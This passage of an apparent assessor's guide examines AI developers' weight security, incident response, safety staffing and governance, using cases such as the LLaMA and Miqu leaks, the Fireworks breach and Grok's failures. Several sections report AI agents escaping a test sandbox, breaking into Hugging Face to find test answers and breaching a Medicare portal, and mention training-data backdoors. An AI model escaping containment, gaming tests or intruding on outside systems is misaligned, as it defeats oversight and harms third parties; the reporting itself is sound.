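Meta's LLaMA was a more serious loss. In February 2023 Meta announced this family of language models, the largest with 65 billion weights, and offered copies to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Many approved applicants already held the files, so nobody had to break into Meta. Meta asked websites to take down copies but defended its release policy and kept approving researchers. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. That July, Meta published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

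In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. It performed so well that people suspected it came from Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said it was an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. He suggested on the model's page that the uploader credit Mistral, rather than demanding the model's removal. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden marker that can help a developer trace a leak but can't undo it.

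RAND says that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, citing the LLaMA and Miqu reports. Both leaked through people the developer had trusted with a copy. Meta and Mistral could have prevented this by refusing to hand out copies, but not by securing their own data centres. An assessor should ask which outsiders hold the weights, and whether they could have used the model on the developer's servers instead.

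A company's age doesn't explain these leaks. Mistral was nine months old when its leak happened, but Meta was 19 years old and had one of the largest security departments in the industry. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, and they are a skewed sample, since the public knows about them only because somebody posted the files. A spy agency would keep its copy secret. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A useful question for a company is therefore how it would find out that someone had copied its weights.

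### Mythos: access without theft

Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release and limited it to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. But a handful of people in a private chat group gained unauthorised access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to a Bloomberg report that Quiroz-Gutierrez summarised. They used the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed the model's location from leaked knowledge of how Anthropic had handled earlier models. They reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, but they had used it continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments."

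These users could send requests to the model, but nothing in the report suggests they had its weights. Mythos kept running on servers that Anthropic or its vendor controlled, so one of them could still close the accounts, read the logs and keep the filters on. But users can do harm with access alone if the model is good at finding security flaws, as Mythos is. RAND also lists distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on the old one's answers, as a slower way to obtain something like the original.

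David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told *Fortune* that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have the model, which is speculation. His first point applies to any limited release, because small risks add up across thousands of users, as they do with leaked keys. A developer planning such a release should expect a leak of access and be able to detect it within hours. Anthropic, one of the better-resourced developers, apparently didn't manage that.

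### What companies disclose and claim

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to protect their "proprietary and unreleased" weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and counted only what the companies had published by the end of that year. Three of the questions were about whether a company described its security practices for weights, had a programme for detecting insider threats, and gave access to the weights only to staff who needed it.

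Weight security had the lowest score of the eight commitments. The average was 17%, against 53% for all the questions together, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and nobody earned all three. Only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. (One passage of the study gives the average as 22.9%, but the companies' scores add up to 8 points out of 48, which is 17%.)

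A zero means that the company published no evidence, and its weights may still be well protected. Wang and colleagues accept that companies have some reason to keep quiet about their defences, but point out that at least one company satisfied each question, so the others could probably say more. They also note that the commitment made little sense for signatories that hardly develop models. The scores don't follow company age. Apple and IBM scored zero, while Anthropic, then three years old, tied for the top. Since xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral never signed, the study can't show whether new entrants do worse.

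By August 2025, four developers had said their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, which meant public safety depended partly on nobody stealing the weights. A post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, compares their statements.

| Developer | Claim about weight security | The blog's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against organised cybercrime and corporate spies, except through insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights | Adequate if true, but the exception is dubious |
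| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no attacker named | A guess: slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 | Credible, but too low for its models |
| xAI | Enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" | Very implausible, with no justification given |

The blog post argues that these models needed SL3 because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. Anthropic's exception is important for the same reason. Many attackers can take over an insider's computer, so a company vulnerable to theft by insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. According to the post, Anthropic added the exception shortly before it had to meet the standard.

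These are one critic's judgements from public documents, and they are harsher on some companies than Thiergart's estimate that May. She put most frontier labs at the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much lower. She is better informed because she works with the labs' security staff, but she called her figures informal and did not say which labs were behind.

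All these statements are more than a year old, and models have become far more capable since. A current claim is useful if the developer specifies which attackers it covers, states whether they include insiders, and names an outside team that has tried to extract the weights. The claim from xAI, the only new entrant among the four developers, met at most the first of these conditions, though OpenAI's was even vaguer.

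### When the developer publishes its weights

For open-weight models, most of this protection stops mattering once the weights are released. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download. The developer can't rely on safeguards inside the model either. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to make open models unlearn dangerous knowledge, which other researchers reversed by retraining the models on fewer than 100 examples. A low security level for published weights is therefore not a debt and shouldn't count against a company. This makes Meta's zero in the White House study hard to interpret.

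Before release, an open-weight developer has as much to protect as any other developer. It can't withdraw weights once they are published, so the final safety tests are its last chance to decide not to publish. If someone steals the model before then, the developer loses that choice. The developer may also hold models it never intends to publish, such as versions without safety training or a stronger model that it sells only as a service. Mistral was already known for open models when its Miqu model leaked, but it had not chosen to publish that one.

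Users' data needs the same protection whether or not the weights are public. DeepSeek published its reasoning model's weights days before Wiz found users' chats in an open database. A developer may also host private versions of an open model, trained on business customers' own documents, and those customers would not want their versions released.

The systems used for training need protection against tampering, which arguably matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Once someone discovers the problem, the developer of a closed model can replace it on its own servers, but thousands of users may have copies of an open model, and its developer can only ask them to switch. Thiergart argues that a rival state may want to sabotage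 a developer's next model even if it already has models of the same quality and no need to steal one. An assessor of an open-model developer should ask who can change the training data, who can change the files on the download page, and how a user could tell that either had happened.

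## How to judge incident procedures

Any sizable developer will eventually leak a key, lose control of an account or release a model that misbehaves, so an assessor needs to know what the company does next. A working procedure has five steps: staff detect the problem, contain it, investigate it, notify the people affected and fix the cause. The steps overlap. A company often has to warn customers before it finishes investigating, because they can't replace a stolen key until they know it was stolen.

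The same steps cover safety incidents, such as a chatbot that starts posting abuse. Staff contain these incidents by switching off a feature or restoring an earlier version.

| Step | Record to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | When the harm began, when the company noticed, and who or what noticed it | Outsiders find most of the company's incidents |
| Contain | Every key, account or feature that staff switched off, with the time and a test that it no longer works | Staff delete a leaked file but leave the key working |
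| Investigate | A timeline built from logs, with a note of which logs are missing | "No evidence" of theft, with no word on what staff checked |
| Notify | Dated copies of every notice, and the name of the person who can approve one | Customers learn of the incident from the press |
| Correct | Every fix, with an owner, a deadline and a test result | Fixes cover only the exact fault behind the last incident |

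Two intervals are worth calculating from these records. The time from first harm to containment shows how long the damage lasted, and the time from detection to notification shows how long the company knew before it told its customers. A quick fix can hide slow detection. DeepSeek closed its open database within an hour of a warning, but only after outsiders had found it.

A company that has never had a serious incident can show the record of a drill instead. The assessor should choose the scenario, such as the discovery at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that a key giving access to the model weights is on GitHub.

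### Fireworks AI on a timeline

Fireworks AI is a Californian company that runs open-weight models for other businesses and helps them train their own versions. It doesn't build frontier models, but it grew as fast as the companies that do, and its customers published enough for outsiders to check the dates it gave. It was founded in 2022 and has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). Bordeaux, a fellow at the investor research group Contrary, put its staff at 304 in August 2026.

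Most of the dates below come from *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's comparison of the public notices. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds the dates of Fireworks' first bulletin and second detection.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds someone misusing its internal credentials and starts to contain the breach |
| 7 October | An intruder uses compromised credentials to reach Uber's data |
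| 9 October | Fireworks warns Uber, which cuts its connections the same day, and publishes a first bulletin |
| 13 October | Uber establishes that the intruder accessed personal information |
| 23 October | Criminals attack a cloud company that hosts Fireworks' research machines |
| 24 October | An intruder uses that company to reach Fireworks' development machines, and Fireworks detects it |
| 29 October | A malicious extension appears in the marketplace of Cursor, a coding tool |
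| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion, a maker of workplace software, that intruders accessed a small set of its data |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that this may include customers' data |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes a fuller account |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with state attorneys general |

Detection worked reasonably well. Fireworks noticed the second intrusion on the day it happened, and the first before any known customer complaint. But it hasn't said how the intruder got the credentials used in the first intrusion, so outsiders can't tell how long the intruder had been using them.

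Containment was too slow the first time. The intruder reached Uber's data the day after Fireworks began its response, and took names, addresses and images of driving licences. According to filings reported in HotHardware's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026), 149,346 people were affected. Uber cut its connections as soon as it heard from Fireworks, so a phone call on 6 October might have prevented the theft, even though Fireworks could have said little then except "cancel the keys you gave us".

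The investigation started badly but improved. On 9 October Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached account or model data. A month later, after work by the security firm Palo Alto Networks, it reported that the intruder had obtained billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Early bulletins are bound to be incomplete, and silence until November would have been worse, but the first bulletin gave customers little reason to act quickly. A report of no evidence is reassuring only if the company also says which logs it has read and whether a theft would have shown up in them.

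Fireworks notified some customers quickly and others slowly. It told Uber within three days of the first discovery, but it told Notion 27 days after the first discovery and nine days after the second. It is unclear which of the two breaches exposed Notion's data. The first warning also understated the problem. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the initial set contained only artificial test data. Fireworks raised the possibility of real customer data four days later. On 8 November it confirmed the final set, which included transcripts of customers' AI chats, most of which had nothing linking them to a person or company. Notion contacted the affected customers the next day.

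Fireworks had about 33 customers for every employee, so working out what each customer had lost was a big job. A person familiar with the second breach told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that it alone involved tens of thousands of files. A company can prepare for this by keeping a record of where each customer's data is stored.

The corrections look serious, though it is too early to know whether they work. 杨 reports that Fireworks replaced the affected credentials, removed access rights that accounts didn't need, tightened its network and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment. It also switched off some self-service dataset uploads and downloads, which inconveniences paying customers. The unneeded access rights were ordinary security debt, which Fireworks removed during an emergency. The second intrusion came 18 days after Fireworks discovered the first.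 A full review of outside access after the first intrusion would have included the cloud supplier.

Fireworks' customers had weaknesses too. Uber had built the cloud storage for Fireworks, and David notes that its alerts never went off. At Cursor, the key that Fireworks exposed gave access to old coding sessions, a few of which contained working credentials. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says the intruder used these to get into its internal tools, and from there put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's servers. The copy stayed up for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor's own monitoring caught the intruder, and the company told users within about a day how to check their machines. Cursor added secret scanning to all its code repositories only after the incident, though it could have done so from the start.

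The three customers all blame Fireworks, but no one has publicly confirmed that one intruder was behind everything. Fireworks attributes the attack to criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it. Victims can face large bills, and Greig cites Google investigators who saw more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. A young company that sells access to models is therefore a target for ordinary criminals as well as foreign spies.

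### Did xAI's fixes for Grok prevent the next failure?

An assessor can judge the last step, correction, only by what happens later, so a single incident provides little evidence. xAI has a longer record. Its chatbot, Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X, failed conspicuously three times in nine months.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It had given a similar explanation in February, when a co-founder blamed a colleague for instructions telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This time xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and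 set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. According to xAI's apology, a software update had brought back old instructions to match the tone of other users' posts and not to worry about offending people. The update was live for 16 hours. Staff noticed the posts in the morning and disabled the bot that afternoon, so the monitoring promised in May may have helped a little. The promised review didn't help, because either xAI's reviewers approved the update or it reached millions of users without review. xAI removed the old code and published a new prompt.

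In the third failure, users found in late December 2025 that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to put them in revealing clothes or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted image generation on X to paying users on 9 January and said on 14 January that it had blocked such edits of real people for all users. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised images from most of their requests.

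The May fix didn't prevent the July failure, although bad instructions caused both incidents and they were only eight weeks apart. It is less fair to expect either fix to have prevented the third incident, because rules about prompts have little to do with what an image editor will draw, and new features bring new kinds of failure at every developer. But xAI had a warning here as well. In August 2025, a reporter for The Verge got topless video clips of a celebrity from Grok's new video tool without asking for nudity.

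In all of these cases, it would have helped to test every change to a prompt, the surrounding code or a feature against a wide range of harmful requests before it reached X, and to give someone the authority to hold it back. xAI instead repaired the part that had broken. Containment also got slower, from 16 hours in July to at least 16 days in the winter. xAI's two leaked keys fit the same pattern.

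Regulators reacted more strongly each time. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts and Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok altogether. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general ordered xAI on 16 January to stop producing such images, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January. xAI introduced some of its restrictions only after governments had begun to act, so they are poor evidence of what its own procedure would have achieved.

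SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, has set aside roughly $530 million for litigation, part of it linked to Grok. American companies normally record such a sum when they consider a loss probable and can estimate it, so it is a forecast rather than a fine. If only a tenth of it concerned Grok, that would be about $53 million, enough to pay 100 testers $530,000 each.

### Hugging Face, OpenAI and the shared testing vendor

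Established developers also had serious incidents and gaps in their procedures in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, got online, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. METR later found that about 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had joined the attack.

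OpenAI (2026) reports that its own security team noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and begun to contain it by the time the two companies made contact. Hugging Face therefore had to begin responding without knowing where the attack came from. OpenAI did better afterwards. It restricted access to the unreleased model involved, accepted tighter controls that slowed its research, and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two independent AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. It also published several updates, some of them unflattering.

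Hugging Face is a much smaller company, and its response compares well with OpenAI's. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several groups of its servers over a weekend. An AI-assisted alarm system detected them. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, hired forensic specialists and informed the police. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) in the same week it detected the intrusion, five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause.

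To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, which also meant it didn't have to send the stolen credentials to another company. A small developer can cheaply do the same if it chooses and tests such a model before an incident. Hugging Face's procedures also had weak spots. The intruders had been at work over a weekend, and one of the company's later improvements was to make sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

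OpenAI took much longer to give notice in another case. One of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". At least two months passed between the breach and the warning, twice as long as Notion waited for Fireworks. The delay could reflect slow detection, slow notification or both.

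The best comparison between developers comes from a problem they shared. In May, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, ran tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real outside systems. OpenAI said its models had been told they were in a simulation, but its test environment had live internet access by mistake. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed the developers in late July and later confirmed that all the breaches were part of the same issue. The public learned of the breaches one company at a time over seven weeks, ending with Google in mid-September.

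Since the four developers had the same supplier and learned of the incident at about the same time, the gap between their disclosures probably has more to do with the companies than with the incident. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because one developer may have had more logs to read or more victims to trace. An assessor could ask each developer when it told the owners of the systems its models had entered, which is more urgent than telling the press. The episode shows that older, well-funded companies don't always announce incidents promptly, but it can't show whether younger ones would have been slower, because none of the four is a new entrant.

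### Why counting incidents misleads

A company's public incident count depends on how many incidents happen, what share of them the company notices, and what share of those become public. OpenAI would come out badly in a ranking by this count, since it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, but its total also depends on how much it notices and discloses.

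Suppose company A has ten incidents in a year, notices nine and publishes eight. Company B has 40, notices ten and publishes one. By the public count, A looks eight times worse than B, although it had a quarter as many incidents and noticed all but one. If customers or regulators then punish A for the eight it published, both companies learn to look for incidents less carefully and publish fewer of them.

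After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records and found that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services. A developer that didn't search would have had no such intrusions to report. A company that never tests its models' hacking abilities also can't have an accident during such a test. Its models may still be just as capable, in which case its customers will be the first to find out.

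Grok's worst answers appeared on a public social network, where anyone could take a screenshot. A model that gave the same answers inside a private company's software might never make the news. xAI's failures were therefore unusually easy to see, which is a partial defence of the company but doesn't explain why the failures kept happening.

A company may also have many incidents because it is careless, so a long list of them isn't a good sign in itself. Laws that require reports will remove some of the bias, but no company can report what it hasn't noticed. Comparing companies by the share of incidents they found before outsiders did, or by whether the same kind of failure came back after a fix, is more reliable than comparing raw counts. Events that affected several companies at once, such as the Fireworks breach and Irregular's faulty tests, are also useful because each company faced a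 similar problem.

An assessor with access to the company should ask for its internal incident log, including minor cases and near misses, and compare it with what the company has published. An empty log at a company with several hundred employees most likely means that nobody is recording incidents.

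## How to judge safety and security staffing

Keeping an incident log, responding to warnings from outsiders and testing models before release all take staff time. An assessor should ask who does this work, how much time they have for it, and whether they can delay a launch.

### What to count

Four kinds of work are worth counting separately: testing models for dangerous abilities, preventing misuse by customers, alignment research (getting models to do what their developers intend), and information security. They need different skills, so a company with 40 alignment researchers and no security engineers can still have its model weights stolen.

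Staff counts should be in full-time equivalents. If a company lists 20 safety staff, but only five work on safety full time, five half time and ten one day a week, it has 9.5 full-time equivalents. That number is most useful as a share of technical staff or relative to the number of models the company releases each year.

Who is on call also matters. People on call can sleep, so an on-call rota takes fewer people than a round-the-clock watch, but in a team of three each person would be on call for 17 weeks a year.

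Safety headcounts are hard to compare because companies classify jobs differently. OpenAI includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in its safety teams, while another company might count the same people as research staff. At xAI, a "human data" team oversees hundreds of "AI tutors" who label Grok's answers. Counting the tutors as safety staff would make xAI look very well staffed. But *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* report by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes tutors who spent part of 2025 training Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

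Suppliers also make headcount harder to interpret, because a start-up can buy hacking tests from a company such as Irregular without hiring anyone. This is often sensible, since good testers are scarce. But a supplier can't stop a launch, and someone inside the company still has to understand the results. An assessor can ask for the contracts and for the name of the employee who reads the reports.

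### The public figures

In its survey for the July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their technical safety teams and say roughly how many full-time technical staff each had. Of the five that answered, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". The figure covers a team working on immediate product safety, such as filters and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), rather than longer-term research.

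| Developer | Public figure for safety staff |
|---|---|
| xAI (new) | Two or three people on the AI safety team for most of 2025, according to former employees; nothing more recent |
| DeepSeek, Mistral (new) | None; neither answered the survey |
| Thinking Machines, Reflection, Safe Superintelligence (new) | None; the Index doesn't cover them |
| Z.ai | "10+" technical staff in one team, 2026 |
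| OpenAI | "Dozens" on teams comparable to xAI's, according to the *Washington Post*; its survey answer named teams without numbers |
| Anthropic, Meta | None; both named teams without numbers |
| Google DeepMind | None; it left the question blank |

None of these figures is for information security staff, whom the survey question didn't cover. The only numerical comparison between new and established developers is therefore xAI's two or three people against dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Siddiqui and colleagues got the xAI figure from two people who knew the company. OpenAI was also much larger, so the gap is smaller relative to company size.

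At five of the six new entrants, outsiders can't tell whether each safety team has two people or fifty. A missing figure doesn't mean a company has no safety staff, and Anthropic didn't give one either. A company that won't publish its numbers can still show them to a customer or regulator in confidence, and refusing to do that gives the assessor a reason to worry.

### How growth thins a safety team

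Suppose a company starts the year with 100 employees, ten of whom work on safety and security. By December it has 300 employees, 15 of them on that team. The company can truthfully announce that the team grew by half, but the team's share of the staff has fallen from 10% to 5%. Keeping the old share would have taken 20 safety and security hires instead of five. If the company has also gone from two model releases a year to six, the team's available time per release has dropped from 60 person-months to 30.

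Growth at this speed is common in the industry. The Information reported that Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI went from 375 to 770. By May 2026 Anthropic had around 3,000, according to Palazzolo (2026). If its safety teams had grown by only 50% a year since the end of 2023, their share of the staff would have fallen by almost three quarters. Nothing suggests they grew that slowly, but outsiders can't rule it out without a count of safety staff.

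The example is a bit unfair to companies that hire mostly salespeople. Suppose that 80 of the original 100 employees were technical, including the ten safety staff, and that only 50 of the 200 new hires are. The safety team's share of technical staff then falls only from 12.5% to 11.5%. Testing also takes less work over time, because a company can reuse one model's tests on the next.

Faster releases add to a safety team's work. In a July 2026 memo, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because the company was training and releasing models much faster. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, by aidatumpoint, quotes the memo. An assessor should therefore ask for both the safety team's share of technical staff and its staff time per release, for this year and last.

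### xAI's safety team

Outsiders know more about safety staffing at xAI than at any other new entrant, mainly because former employees have talked. A team of two or three people was supposed to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A small group of senior leaders handled other safety duties, covering product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving, weeks before the scandal over Grok's sexualised images.

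Siddiqui and colleagues also report that safety staff at X had trouble figuring out which xAI team to contact with concerns. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

More people left xAI in February 2026, after SpaceX bought it. Fortune (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left hours after another co-founder, Tony Wu. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reported that at least 11 engineers were leaving too. Half the founding team had now gone, according to *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* (Curry, 2026). Musk suggested that the departures were part of organising xAI more effectively. In March he wrote that it was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". An investor group later complained that SpaceX's share prospectus omitted this post, according to Bloomberg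 Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

Most of these people were not safety staff, so their departures are better evidence of turmoil at xAI than of the state of its safety work. The new organisation chart, which Musk published himself, is more informative about that work. The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* found no safety team on it. A former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever". However, he was anonymous and had left before the reorganisation, and the chart could have left out a small team.

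In July the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its Index on 3 June, and xAI hadn't answered its survey, so it could have missed people hired since January. If xAI now has a real safety team, it could correct the record by publishing the team's size.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court in June 2026, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. In Kim's account, as reported by Reuters and carried in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Musk expected xAI to put proper safety testing in place, but Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored those instructions and rejected Kim's proposals. Kim says Ba fired him in September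 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment.

Kim repeated the main claims before the New York City Council in October. He testified that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said the company had pressed him to bypass safety features, and that his boss had called safety work useless because AI "will kill us all anyway". A SpaceX government relations manager told the hearing that she didn't know about his dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she didn't believe the manager, according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*.

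These remain one side's allegations. Kim has reasons to tell the story this way, since he is seeking damages and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks. Reports of a tiny safety team in 2025 fit his general account but don't show why he lost his job.

An assessor can leave that question open and ask xAI to show which tests a Grok release had to pass in September 2025, who could waive them, and how an employee could report a concern about a manager to someone else.

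### Turnover at OpenAI

OpenAI has lost many safety leaders too. In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke was reported to be leaving after two years as head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists three other recent departures: Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, formerly head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. aidatumpoint counts Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years, which is more people than xAI had on its whole AI safety team in 2025.

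OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024, then dissolved its mission alignment team in February 2026 and moved that team's members to other divisions (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*).

Some of this is ordinary turnover at a company where many executives leave. Fortune (2026) lists three executives who announced their exits in April, the head of enterprise sales in June and the chief executive of applications in July, none of whom ran safety. It also reports that Demis Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August. Developers don't publish turnover rates for safety staff, so nobody can say whether safety staff leave faster than their colleagues.

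A large team can absorb departures that would cripple a small one. If each person independently has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, a team of three has about a 10% chance of losing at least two members, while a team of 30 has almost no chance of losing two thirds of its people. OpenAI, for example, named Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems while it looked for a permanent replacement. An assessor can ask a small company who would do the work if its safety lead resigned tomorrow.

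The reorganisation around Heidecke's exit may matter more than the exit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. She reports to Chen, whose main job is research. This arrangement can get safety staff into a project early, and Glaese previously led OpenAI's alignment work. But it also leaves launch disputes to managers who are responsible for research progress. Ba was responsible for both research and safety at xAI, and if Kim's account is right, research took priority there.

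### Who can stop a release

Safety frameworks should name the person or group that can stop a launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review by the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on this and many other points. Ten scored at least 50% on setting out how they decide whether to release a model. The other two, xAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, scored 10%.

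The frameworks were much weaker on independent checks. The median score for having an executive risk officer, a senior manager who oversees risk, was 0%. Only Anthropic scored well, with 75% for a "Responsible Scaling Officer" who approves training and release decisions, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer makes those decisions or challenges those of others. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit, which means having staff who independently check that the company follows its own rules. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%.

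Those seven included OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, so the gap isn't limited to new companies. A zero means only that the framework doesn't mention the function. Amazon surely employs internal auditors, but its framework doesn't commit them to checking AI risks.

A company with a safety committee may still leave the final decision to its executives. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it, and a board committee can reverse their decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group. It also couldn't establish who at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of its executives. A former xAI employee told The Verge that many decisions about what to ship happened in a company-wide group chat that included Musk.

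A company's written safety commitments can look better than its safety staffing. xAI's framework scored 16% on risk governance overall, slightly above Meta's 15% and Google DeepMind's 12%. It scored 50% on leadership commitment, partly for the statement that xAI "seriously considers safety and security". xAI (2025) opened its December framework with the same words, a few weeks after three of its senior safety leaders announced they were leaving.

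An assessor can check a company's wording against its practice by asking for the last launch that somebody delayed on safety grounds, the name of the person who objected, and the date the model was released. A very young company may not have had a reason to delay a launch, but one that has released a dozen models without a delay should explain who could have delayed one.

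## How to read published frameworks and outside ratings

Most people who have to judge an AI developer can read its safety framework and outside reviewers' ratings, but will never see its incident log or interview its security staff. The framework and ratings are easy to misread, because a framework records what a company promises, and each rating covers only part of what the company does.

### What companies promised in Seoul

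In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included IBM, founded in 1911, and xAI and Mistral, both about a year old. Four more companies (Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

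AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, sets out what a framework should contain. A company should name the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it will keep the risks below them, and describe what it will do if it can't, which in the extreme case means not developing or deploying the model at all. The signatories also promised to protect unreleased weights from intruders and insiders, to report publicly on what their models can do, and to give reasons when they change their approach.

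The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. But they include a good test for anyone reading a framework: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) describes how the company's existing governance fits the Seoul objectives, but METR doesn't count it as a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

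### SaferAI's review of 12 frameworks

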